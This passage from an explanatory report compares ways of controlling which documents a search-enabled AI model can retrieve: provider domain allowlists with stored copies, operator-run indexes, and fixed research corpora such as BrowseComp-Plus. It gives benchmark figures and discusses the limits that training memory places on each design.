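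The smallest change is to combine an allowlist with OpenAI's stored-copy mode, which keeps the search tool off the live web but gives it older information. The added stability is limited because OpenAI decides when to update the copies, and its guide offers no way to choose a dated version or list what is stored. OpenAI's sample request for this mode is for the date the Eiffel Tower opened to the public, with a source. Any current model can answer this without searching, so a correct date wouldn't show that the model had used the stored pages.

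A company can go further by running its own index. When a company connects Anthropic's Claude Desktop to its own search server, the app stops offering the model provider's search and sends the search terms to that server, which has 15 seconds to respond. If the server also handles page fetches, it could supply a stored copy of each page without contacting the live site.

With both arrangements in place, the company can list every document that search and fetch can return, and the collection changes only when the company changes it. The company can switch from one country's guidance to the other's by replacing the documents or pointing the app to another index. The app can also record every search for audit, but the company has to turn on a setting to include the search terms. The company has to restrict shell commands and connected tools separately.

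The company then takes on work a search provider would otherwise do. It has to obtain the documents, get permission to use them where necessary, and collect new versions. If it updates the index every Sunday, a warning issued on Monday will be missing for almost a week. Questions that the collection doesn't cover will go unanswered, even if the open web answers them well.

Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. *Atlas* (2022) describes a later system that also searched an index of Wikipedia. The index took up 49 GB of memory on graphics processors, and a larger one that added pages from a general web crawl took up 587 GB. Compressing them to 4 GB and 50 GB caused no serious loss of accuracy, so even the larger index could fit on a single graphics processor. A few thousand pages from a health agency would need far less memory.

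Research benchmarks with a fixed corpus best meet the conditions on inspection and stability. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, and everyone who uses it searches the same collection, so researchers can change one part of a system and measure the effect. When Chen and colleagues replaced an older keyword search method with a newer method, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% on the same documents. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6% with the keyword search and 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the supporting documents. Answers to hard questions like these can depend heavily on what the model receives.

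Building the collection was labor-intensive. Of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, 124 were dropped because o3 provided no usable evidence, another 137 because pages were unavailable, and 175 more after human checking. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours on the checking, or about half an hour for each question that remained. Even though the collection was built around known questions, it covered only about two-thirds of them.

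Enlarging a collection can make answers more or less accurate, depending on the search method. Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the collection had 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times the original number. With the newer search method, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a small open model, fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, probably because the added pages pushed some of the useful ones down the ranking. With keyword search, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. Operators who widen a boundary to improve coverage should therefore retest the old questions.

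Researchers can also exchange one fixed corpus for another. *CORE* (2026) tests its search method for research agents on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, once with their original documents and once with ClimbMix, a web collection that other people built without those questions in mind. A separate test uses about six million English Wikipedia articles from November 1, 2023. Anyone can state exactly what that snapshot contains, but it has nothing about later events.

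| Design | Can the operator list the contents? | When do the contents change? | What can the operator exchange? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain list with live search | No, only the pages already consulted | When a site, index or ranking changes | The permitted sites | Answers can change without explanation |
| Domain list with stored copies | No, only the pages already consulted | When the provider updates its copies or index | The permitted sites | Older pages |
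| Operator-run index | Yes | When the operator updates it | Every document | Collecting and updating documents |
| Fixed research corpus | Yes | Never, within one version | The whole collection | Old information and limited coverage |

The table has no column for closure because none of these designs provides it. They all control the text that enters the model during use, but training memory is already in the model by then. The evidence-removal experiment controlled every document in the index, and the models still answered 6.2% of the questions correctly. To swap the memory as well, an operator would have to train a different model, and the advantage of an index was avoiding that training.

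Operators can settle for the weaker condition that a permitted document must support every claim in an answer. Software or a human reviewer can compare each claim with the retrieved text and reject any that lack support. This rule allows the model to remember an answer first and find a supporting page afterwards. A hospital can usually accept that, because its agency's page does support what the patient reads. The check would also catch the remembered warning about fever, which the swap test missed.

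An evaluator who wants to measure searching can't accept answers from memory, because a model that remembers the answer has an easier task than one that has to find it. Questions about very recent facts avoid this problem for a time. The LiveBrowseComp questions date from the first half of 2026, and later models may have learned the answers in training. The researchers would need to keep writing new questions.
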